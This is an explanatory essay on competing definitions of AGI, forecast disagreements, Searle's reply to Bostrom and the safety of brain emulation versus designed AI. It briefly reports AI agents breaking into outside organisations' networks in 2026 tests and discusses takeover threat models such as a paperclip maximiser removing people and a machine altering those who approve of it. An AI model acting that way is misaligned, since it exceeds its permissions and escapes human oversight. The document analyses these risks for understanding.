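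The workplace test matters because it is the closest of these to the charter's definition. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it on tasks from 44 occupations, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor. This result weakens the claim that Astra was the model that met the definition, though it doesn't show that Astra fails it, because single tasks are not whole jobs.

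The procedure could not have settled whether Astra is an AGI, because it doesn't choose between the definitions. Its author also did all the scoring alone, and other people might score the same definitions differently. But the procedure could have required Brockman and Huang to say which definition they meant, and recorded that Brockman was selling the model and Huang was selling the chips.

A contract needs only an agreed threshold. The law makes people adults at 18 without settling what maturity is, and Microsoft and OpenAI could have agreed on a list of tests and paid according to the results. The public has no such agreement, and nobody has the authority to impose one. Aguilera Briones wants governments to develop that authority so they don't have to accept whatever threshold the companies choose.

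If Brockman and Huang had been made to choose a definition, most would not have suited them. AGI had arrived months or years before September 2026 under the permissive definitions, and nobody had shown that any system met the demanding ones. Of the definitions people applied to Astra, only Forrester's dated AGI's arrival to Astra's release, and only for a first stage that requires close supervision.

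## How much do differing definitions explain differing timelines?

People who give different dates for AGI are often forecasting different things, but that explains only part of their disagreement. Even when the definition is nearly the same, forecasters can be decades apart, and the wording of the question can change their answers by decades.

### The same experts, two dates

The best evidence about wording is a survey from October 2023, which is now more useful for this than as a forecast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, about 15 percent of those they contacted. They randomly chose which of two questions about human-level AI a respondent would get:

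- *Tasks* (1,714 answers). When will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
- *Occupations* (774 answers). When will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers?

Both questions told people to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Two earlier surveys in the series had produced a similar gap:

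| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Differences in evidence can't explain the gap, because the two groups were random samples of the same researchers and knew much the same things on average. The definitions don't explain it in any obvious way either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, reasonably assumed that a less demanding definition should produce earlier dates. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The occupations milestone should therefore come no later than the tasks milestone, but respondents put it 69 years later.

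Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible reasons:

- Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
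- The word "occupations" may have made people think of physical work.
- Some people may have forecast when employers would use the machines, despite the instructions.

The suggestion about physical work fits badly with the jobs people named. The largest categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and science, with 77. People who mainly doubted robots' physical skills would have named manual jobs such as plumbing. The effect of thinking about particular jobs seems a more likely explanation, since it is easy to agree that machines will do "every task" without picturing any specific task, but the survey can't show which explanation is correct.

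The format of the question mattered too. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of meeting the definition, and the other half gave the probability that it would do so by fixed years. For tasks, the 50 percent date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, although the definition was the same.

The raw answers also show how much people disagreed when they read the same words. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median answer among people who named years put an even chance 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations. Answers about tasks alone ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th. So changing the wording multiplied the median answer by 3.5, while two people who read the same wording could easily differ by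 a factor of seven.

Adamczewski thinks the two questions are really one question, and combines the answers into a single forecast with a median of 2073. That date is hard to interpret because it falls between two groups of answers that are decades apart, and the gap between them is more informative than the median. Adamczewski advises against quoting only the median, and gives a better reason for combining the answers, which is that readers otherwise see only one of them. Of 20 papers that cited the survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

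AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey says its team ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 the page still described the results as "coming soon".

### Two kinds of "general AI" on Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus, people can update their predictions whenever they like. It has separate questions about "weakly general" and "general" AI, with fairly concrete criteria:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
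|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for a person in a typed conversation | Pass for a person for two hours, using text, images and sound, while judges try to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to; match the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics exam | Answer expert-level questions in many subjects; solve hard programming problems |
| Other skills | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Use a robot to assemble a model car from its instructions |

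In both cases, a single system must do everything. The rules in Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* exclude a collection of specialised programs. The rules accept either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

The forecasts for the two questions have moved quite differently:

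| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| By June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | Not available |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) provides the figures for October 2025, and Metaculus' list of questions about AGI provides the latest ones. From the earlier figures to the later ones, the forecast gap between weak and general AI shrank from over five and a half years to just over three. We should expect this if forecasters think progress is speeding up. When AI improves quickly, it takes less time to go from meeting an easy definition to meeting a hard one, so the choice of definition changes the date by fewer years.

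Metaculus's question on weak AGI shows how specific criteria can go wrong. Its forecast once stood at 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the betting site Manifold. That date has passed, and the latest figures show the Metaculus question still open. One person on Manifold bet against weak AGI because the criteria include the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and require a single system. Few people would call skill at that game the main thing that current models lack. Developers may have little reason to teach it to a leading model under the question's conditions, in which case the forecast is partly about whether anyone will try.

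Metaculus forecasters also expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to their latest date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months *before* they expect general AI. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because medians from different groups of forecasters don't add up exactly. But the model car requirement may partly explain the order, because a superintelligence without a sufficiently dexterous robot wouldn't count as general AI under these rules.

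### The 2026 forecasts by milestone

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave its panel a much more careful definition of AGI. The system has to be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with very good forecasting records.

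Other forecasters expect powerful AI much sooner. One milestone used by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", is the "Automated Coder". It arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project brought its forecasts forward sharply in November, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

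Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave slower forecasts in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. One was about an *intelligence explosion*, a burst of progress in which AI systems build better AI systems.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Median of mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median of 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
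| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

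The AI Futures Project forecasts 2027 for the automation of AI research, which is one occupation, done mostly at a computer. Erdil's forecast of 2040 is for "full automation", which sounds as if it includes the work of every electrician and nurse. Someone could consistently believe both forecasts, so the 13-year gap between them isn't necessarily a disagreement.

The two forecasts about beating experts are much easier to compare. Erdil's probability is lower even though he allows an extra year. Part of the difference could come from his milestone, because he was forecasting an intelligence explosion and AI might also overtake experts through steadier progress. But he expects full automation around 2040, so he probably doesn't think steadier progress will overtake experts by 2029 either, and most of the difference seems to be real disagreement. The difference is also smaller than the headline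 suggests. The AI Futures Project's most cautious figure is 35 percent, and people who say 35 percent and 20 percent should agree about much of what to prepare for.

The AI Futures Project and the expert panel, by contrast, would probably disagree even more if they used the same definition. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional at most desk work, yet the project gives the harder milestone roughly even odds before 2028, while the panel's median for the easier one is 2050. The panel answered about six months earlier and had to allow time for the system to go on sale, become affordable and convince most of its members, but those differences seem unlikely to account for two decades.

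### What people still disagree about

Forecasters can disagree about timelines even when they are predicting the same milestone. Erdil, then at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, debated his colleague Matthew Barnett about when AI would drive substantial economic growth. Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett expected 10 to 15. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, they disagreed mainly about whether *agency*, the ability to pursue goals in the world, is a much harder problem than specialised skills. A better definition of AGI wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about how AI will develop.

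When forecasters change milestones, it is also hard to tell how far they have changed their minds. In 2025 Erdil told Patel that AGI was about three decades away. His later median for full automation was 2040, about 15 years sooner. He has surely become less sceptical, but if by "AGI" he had meant something less than full automation, his forecast moved by more than 15 years.

Sometimes neither of two people has "shorter timelines" overall, because each expects some milestones sooner than the other does. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did, but expected AI that beats top experts at nearly everything later. The commenter thought the step from programming to everything else would take longer, a disagreement that a single date for AGI would have hidden.

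### Should people stop saying "AGI"?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term "AGI" had stopped being useful. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI could filter spam or read postcodes, it was so far from all of these ideas that the differences between them hardly mattered, and "AGI" was a clear enough name for something much more general.

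AI's abilities are very uneven, so a system can meet one definition years before another. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on expert-level mathematics than on business workflows. If AI had improved evenly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a person, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and their differences might never have mattered. Toner thinks the best systems have now reached the stage where some people say that AGI has already arrived and others expect to wait a decade or more.

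She imagines three people who all say "AGI". One means an existing model that can use tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without us, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain and is conscious. They could talk for a long time before noticing that they meant different things.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the older use of the term with an analogy to driving. A destination can seem vaguer as we approach it without having been incoherent from the start. Someone who leaves Edinburgh for London can follow signs to "London" for hours. Near the edge of the city, the driver needs to know whether to head for Heathrow or Greenwich, but "London" was still a good answer to "Where are you going?" in Edinburgh.

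The analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks the current confusion proves that AGI was always meaningless, but a weak reply to Toner, who agrees that the term used to be helpful. If anything, it supports her advice, because a driver who has reached the edge of London needs a more specific destination, such as a street.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers who all say they are working towards AGI may have different goals. They wanted the field to pursue multiple goals, each more specific than AGI, and to involve people from more disciplines in choosing them.

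This objection is stronger against a research goal than against a forecast, because a vague goal can direct money and talent towards something that nobody has examined or defended, while a vague forecast mostly wastes the time of people who argue about it. Still, a goal can be worth having without being precise. Medical researchers have no agreed definition of health, and they do well by working on particular diseases. AI researchers could likewise keep a loose ambition to build general systems, provided they also say what each project is for.

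### Do specific milestones work better?

Toner suggests that people who expect AI to change everything at some point should name the milestone they have in mind and explain why it matters. Fully automated AI research matters because it could lead to an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as a person could cause enormous and permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI, which could supply its own energy and chips, would no longer need people. If AI became conscious, we would have to reconsider how we treat it. These milestones could arrive years apart, so a predicted date for one shouldn't be read as a prediction for the others.

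Toner recommends the term "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's because she thinks the concept is still distant enough to be useful. Her advice soon became outdated, since the US government now uses the term for AI in general.

We can find out sooner that a forecast is wrong if it concerns a specific milestone rather than something like "AGI by 2050". The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the public's was 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts already looked too low, with more than seven months of the year left.

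However, people can forecast badly even when the milestone is specific. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050. OpenAI announced its solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years after the survey, more than two decades earlier than forecast.

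A specific definition also has to be worded consistently. In one article, the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional in the main text but with "the top human performance", a considerably higher standard, in a footnote. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also revised an earlier report that had presented forecasts of what panellists would say as forecasts of what would happen. The two can differ a lot if experts are slow to admit that a machine has caught up with them.

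Specific milestones are better for most purposes, as long as people choose them for their consequences rather than for ease of testing. Playing *Montezuma's Revenge* was easy to test but turned out to have little to do with what people wanted to know. The Automated Coder milestone is harder to measure from outside a company, but reaching it would be important evidence about how fast AI research might go.

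Forecasting several milestones is better still. By November 2026 some writers were doing this informally. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if trends continued, superintelligent AI researchers, or even AI capable of all remote work or of overthrowing governments, might arrive within a year. Someone could reasonably accept the first possibility and reject the others. If forecasters gave separate dates for AI research, other computer work and physical work, readers could see which step was in dispute and look for evidence on it.

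## How does the confusion affect arguments about AI risk?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that machines far cleverer than people might destroy humanity. In *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his October 2014 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, Searle replied that computers can't want to destroy anyone. But Bostrom's argument was about what very capable machines would do, and Searle answered it with a claim about whether they have minds.

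### Searle's reply to Bostrom

Searle says that when a person adds 2 and 2, the addition is real whatever anyone else thinks. When a pocket calculator does it, he says, only the electrical changes are real in this way, and they count as addition because people interpret them as addition. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes this passage and calls it a semantic quibble, saying that if a machine were arguing the point with us, it would hardly matter what we called its activity.

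Searle holds that Deep Blue didn't literally play chess against Kasparov either, because it wasn't conscious of playing, or of anything else. The rest of his argument, in passages quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes roughly like this:

1. To set out to destroy us on its own, a machine would need motivation.
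2. Real motivation requires consciousness.
3. Computers aren't conscious. We only design them to behave as if they had a psychology.
4. So the prospect of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us "is not a real danger".

The third step rests on the Chinese room argument. Searle accepts that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine takes him to mean that computers, like other tools, are dangerous only when people misuse them.

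Searle also considers the objection that only behaviour matters. He agrees that if a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. But he thinks a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" is different, because the malice would have to be real.

### A machine without malice

Bostrom wasn't worried about malice. As MIRI points out, he described his definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. He added in a footnote that, contrary to Searle's view, a machine could have true intentionality, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentions neither passage. He also says Bostrom warns that intelligent computers will arrive "soon", although Bostrom thought the AI experts in a recent survey were too confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2100.

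Bostrom's favourite example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It works out that people would try to stop it from turning the galaxy into paperclips, so it gets rid of them, even though it doesn't hate them.

Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, gives a more general version of this argument. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a factory uses one unit of river water for each widget, and the river has 100 units. If the objective is the number of widgets, *w*, the best plan is to make 100 and leave the river dry. If the objective is *w* + 10√(100 − *w*), which also gives some value to the leftover water, the best plan is to make 75 widgets and leave 25 units. The first plan is worse for the river's fish, but it doesn't require any ill will towards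 them.

Searle's argument goes wrong because "motivation" changes meaning between the first step and the second. It can mean a felt desire or a tendency to choose whatever actions bring about some outcome. The claim that motivation requires consciousness is plausible only for felt desire, but a machine would need only the tendency to set out to destroy us. To rule that out, Searle would have to show that nothing unconscious can pursue an outcome skilfully, and he has already accepted that unconscious computers can win at chess.

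In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström shows that the danger from an AI depends little on whether it really has a mind. He grants for the sake of argument that the Chinese room argument works, and puts a "z" (for "zombie") in front of every mental term he applies to a computer. Searle had conceded that a program could in principle reproduce all of a person's outward behaviour. A person can come to want to wipe out humanity, so an emulation of that person could come to *z-want* it, and would then act as that person would have.

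Häggström's other example is an ordinary chess program that adjusts how it scores positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to give a high score to positions with both rooks on the c-file, one of the board's columns, and so keep moving its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. The program has then formed a z-desire, and it makes no difference to its opponent whether this is a z-desire or a desire.

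Software can also be dangerous when nobody misuses it. MIRI recounts that in 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Nobody was misusing the software, and it had no wish to ruin the firm. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, describes a machine that acts to win approval and learns that the easiest way is to change the people who give it. He says Searle has things backwards, because the danger is in the machine's behaviour.

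Searle's conclusion has two possible defences. One is that he meant only that computers can't be *malicious*, which may be true but wouldn't make them safe. The other is that a machine might need consciousness to plan as well as we do. MIRI accepts that we can't rule this out, since nobody knows what consciousness is for. But the Chinese room can't support this claim about what abilities require, because Searle's imaginary program produces perfect Chinese without understanding it. Bringsjord later set out to refute Searle's criticism of Bostrom and Floridi, and Pietarinen (2016), in *What your computer still can't know*, set out to refute Bringsjord.

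### Others who made the same mistake

People can make this mistake without accepting the Chinese room argument. According to MIRI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI is a tool and not a threat because nobody would soon be able to build a "sentient" or "volitional" machine. Brooks didn't say such machines were impossible, but he too assumed that a dangerous AI would have to resemble an evil person.

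The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, has written on both sides of the question. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he says that computers have no understanding or consciousness and lack "the intelligence even of a mouse". He agrees with the physicist Stephen Hawking that full AI could end the human race, but only in the sense that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse could. Yet in a letter to The New York Review of Books complaining that Searle has misread him, he says that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform us at more and more tasks, and that the pressing problem is what they can achieve, not whether they think. The letter is a good reply to the article, because if a machine can outperform us without any understanding, its lack of understanding is no reason to feel safe.

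In several tests during 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems, and experts could describe the harm without deciding whether the agents had a will of their own. The Hornet, a newsletter for business leaders, called such "rogue" behaviour "just statistics working out in ways we did not predict". That may be so, but it would not reduce the harm to a company whose network an agent had entered. The Hornet also calls the combination of advanced reasoning and no moral responsibility "a dangerous imbalance". It doubts that AI yet threatens human survival, on the grounds that no model has the means to do it. That reason could turn out to be wrong, but unlike Searle's, it is about what the machines can do.

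### From ability to consciousness

The opposite mistake is to treat a machine's abilities as proof that it is conscious. A column in The Next Web (2016) attacking Floridi's article comes close to this. The columnist says that Musk and Hawking have warned that computers can "learn to think for themselves", and then mocks Floridi for doubting "that machines can develop their own consciousness". But the Hawking sentence that Floridi quoted was about the danger of full AI and didn't mention consciousness. The columnist apparently assumed that anyone who expects AI to become powerful must also expect it to become conscious.

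Searle rightly objected to this, telling the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid that it is a fallacy to think enormous computing power gives a computer "psychological relevance". Still, ability may be some evidence of consciousness. If it turned out that only conscious systems can plan far ahead or understand other people, a machine that did both would probably be conscious. Nobody has shown that these abilities require consciousness, so for now they are weak evidence of it.

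An ability is still weaker evidence of consciousness when the ability is talking about oneself. Language models learn from text in which conscious people describe their experiences, so we would expect a model to produce such descriptions whether or not it had experiences. The Hornet tried to get round this by adapting a test that the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed for catching an "AI zombie". Most models said they had no inner life, and all the others except Claude gradually withdrew their claims under cross-examination. The Hornet attributes Claude's persistence to its published constitution, in which Anthropic tells it to express uncertainty about consciousness.

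If training explains Claude's answer, it may well explain the other models' denials too. The test is therefore poor evidence either way, and is much too weak to support The Hornet's conclusion that there is no "I" in AI.

Confusing ability with consciousness can itself be dangerous. In *John Searle and the threat of artificial intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), Ned O'Gorman argues that people often treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires, and that this is already a greater danger than any future machine. Someone who thinks a chatbot cares about her may take its advice when she shouldn't. People who expect a dangerous AI to be angry or resentful may also overlook one that shows no emotion while carrying out a badly chosen goal.

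### Why it matters how the machine was built

Knowing where a machine's goals came from helps us predict what it will do, and where they came from depends partly on how the machine was designed. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three ways to reach human-level AI: emulating a particular person's brain, borrowing some of the brain's principles (often called *neuromorphic* AI), and designing a system from scratch. The table is a rough comparison, based partly on Eth's.

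| | Whole brain emulation | Brain-inspired AI | Designed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely motives | Those of the person copied, if the copy is good enough | Depend on which of the brain's drives the builders include | Depend on the objective and the training |
| Makers' understanding | Familiar behaviour, but a mechanism they only partly understand | May know how it learns without knowing what it has learned | Could be high, but is low for language models |
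| Copying and speed | Easy to copy and speed up, but hard to improve | Easy to copy, with fewer limits from the brain's structure | Easy to copy, with the fewest limits |
| Moral status | Has a mind, for most functionalists; doesn't, for Searle | Unclear; perhaps depends on what the builders copied | Disputed |

Bostrom considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three, and Eth agrees. The brain is messy, so it would be harder to give a chosen set of values to a brain-inspired machine than to a cleanly designed one. An emulation would be even messier, but it would come with compassion and other human values, at least if the person emulated had them. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve that falls as machines become more like a brain and then, for very close copies, rises above where it began. The curve is based on Eth's judgment, not on measurements.

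Work by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes helps explain why a partial copy of the brain might be worse than a full one. In Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he distinguishes the brain's *learning* system from its *steering* system. The learning system, roughly, picks up knowledge and skills during life, while the steering system supplies inborn drives, such as hunger and the wish for company. Engineers who wanted a useful machine could copy the learning system and leave out the drives that make people care about one another, which might produce a machine that learns as well as a person but has no decency.

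Byrnes considers two ways to set such a machine's motives. Its builders could try to control its goals directly or give it something like human social instincts. If the second approach worked, a brain-inspired system could be quite safe, so the low point of Eth's curve isn't inevitable. But researchers would have to know how the brain produces those instincts to copy them.

They might well build the machine before they know that. Byrnes argues in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is dramatically easier than understanding it completely. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognising neural network. He also thinks that, for safety purposes, a brain-like AGI would much resemble a familiar kind of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards. One part predicts what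 will happen, another chooses actions, and a third estimates how good the results will be on several scales. Such a machine could develop goals its makers didn't intend, as the chess program did with its rooks.

The design of a machine is also relevant to whether we could wrong it. An accurate brain emulation would say it was in pain because of the same pattern of causes that makes a person say so. For a functionalist, that makes its words much better evidence of pain than the same words from a language model, which could have learned them from people's descriptions. Owners could make a thousand copies of an emulated worker overnight and delete them when the job was done, which would be an economic advantage but might also be a moral disaster if emulations have minds.

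### Would an emulation be safer?

Bostrom examines three reasons for thinking emulations would be safer than designed AI, and finds problems with each. *Superintelligence 27*, written for an online reading group on his book, summarises the discussion.

One argument that brain emulations would be safer than designed AI is that we already know how people behave. Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. But we only know how unmodified people behave, and owners would want to modify their emulations. A commenter in *Superintelligence 22*, a reading group post, points out that brains evolved to be robust against some kinds of change, but not against editing by software. Bostrom also notes that engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. Most current models are hard to understand, though, so for now this counter-argument is about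 what designers could do.

The second reason, that emulations would inherit human values, depends heavily on the quality of the copy. Bostrom says in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, that a sufficiently faithful emulation would keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thinks cruder versions would probably come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". Someone might sell such a mind as soon as it could do useful work, even if it had lost the person's kindness. Researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute say there is no scientific consensus on what counts as a good enough copy.

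The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes how the values could get lost. Researchers can't measure everything in a brain, so they may use machine learning to fill the gaps and train the emulation until it works. Finding something that works is much easier than finding what the human brain does. The result might be just like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become more alien as its artificial way of learning takes over.

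Even a perfect emulation would inherit human faults. Eth expects people to choose especially ethical volunteers to emulate, but admits that this might not last. In Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by emulations, the market selects the most profitable workers. Some of the traits he expects them to have, such as being patient and law-abiding, would help with safety, but cruelty would not keep a worker from succeeding in a job where it was profitable.

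The third reason is that the change would be slower. According to Eth, the first emulation would be unlikely to take over the world, since none of the seven billion existing human-level intelligences had done so. The brain's tangled structure would also make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly. But unlike a person, an emulation could make a million copies of itself and think 1,000 times faster than everyone else, which is about the speed Hanson expects. Bostrom doubts that the change would necessarily be slower. He adds that a slow change would give people more time to respond but also make it more likely that many competing groups would have the technology, which he thinks is bad.

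### Two transitions instead of one

Even if emulations were quite safe, Bostrom thinks it might be better not to develop them first. Designed AI would eventually be more powerful because the brain's structure doesn't limit it. If emulations came first, humanity would go through one dangerous change when they arrived and another when designed AI did. If designed AI came first and went well, the later arrival of emulations would matter much less.

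Eth replies that emulations could make the later change safer. A team of clever, ethical and very fast emulations would have the best chance of building a safe AI, and if they couldn't do it, ordinary people probably couldn't either. Salamon similarly holds, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, that emulation is not a stable end state but may help. Eth accepts, however, that competition between firms might be fiercer in such an economy. Hurried emulations could then cut corners just as people do.

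The route to emulation is risky too. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem would be bad, because other AI developers would use the partial results to make more capable machines that aren't like people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy mostly agrees, but thinks mapping the brain's connections would do more good than harm.

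By 2026 the question of whether to build emulations or designed AI first looked less practical, because nobody had emulated even a worm accurately, while designed AI was advancing month by month. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI and that the safety case for them is weak. It argues that investing in them now is valuable mainly in a narrow scenario where a worldwide halt to AI development gives the technology time to mature. That seems right, because the safety advantages of emulation belong mainly to faithful copies, which are the hardest to make.

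### Which risks need a mind?

Common arguments about AI risk differ in what they assume about the machine, so a good objection to one may not touch another.

| What the argument needs | Examples | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A mind | Machines suffer in huge numbers; owners wrong an emulation by deleting it; a machine hates us | Good reason to think that such machines have no experiences |
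| General ability | A machine outmanoeuvres humanity in pursuit of some goal; machines replace people in nearly every job | Evidence that machines will lack the necessary range of skills, or that people can control them |
| A particular dangerous ability | A system breaks into computer networks; trading software bankrupts a firm; a chatbot manipulates its users | Evidence that the system lacks that ability, or safeguards against it |

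If Searle's argument worked, it would be a good answer to the first group's worry about computer programs. *Against making up our conscious minds* points out that we needn't worry about preventing artificial suffering if artificial consciousness isn't feasible. But Searle's argument wouldn't answer the same worry about an artificial brain that duplicated the brain's causal powers, since he thinks such a machine would be conscious. He compares it to an artificial heart, which has to pump real blood.

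The arguments in the second group depend on a machine having a wide range of abilities, but not necessarily on its meeting any official definition of AGI. A machine that could plan, persuade people and do science might be able to take over even if it couldn't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. So failing a test of general intelligence is only weak evidence that a system is safe.

For the third group, it doesn't matter whether an AI has a mind or general intelligence. The Hornet reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown weaknesses and exploit well-protected systems unaided. A security team has to respond the same way whether Astra is an AGI, a narrow hacking tool or a conscious being.

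Some arguments start in one group and end in another. An intelligence explosion could begin with a system that is good at AI research and little else, and that system might build a successor that is good at nearly everything. People who wait until a system qualifies as AGI before taking precautions could be too late.
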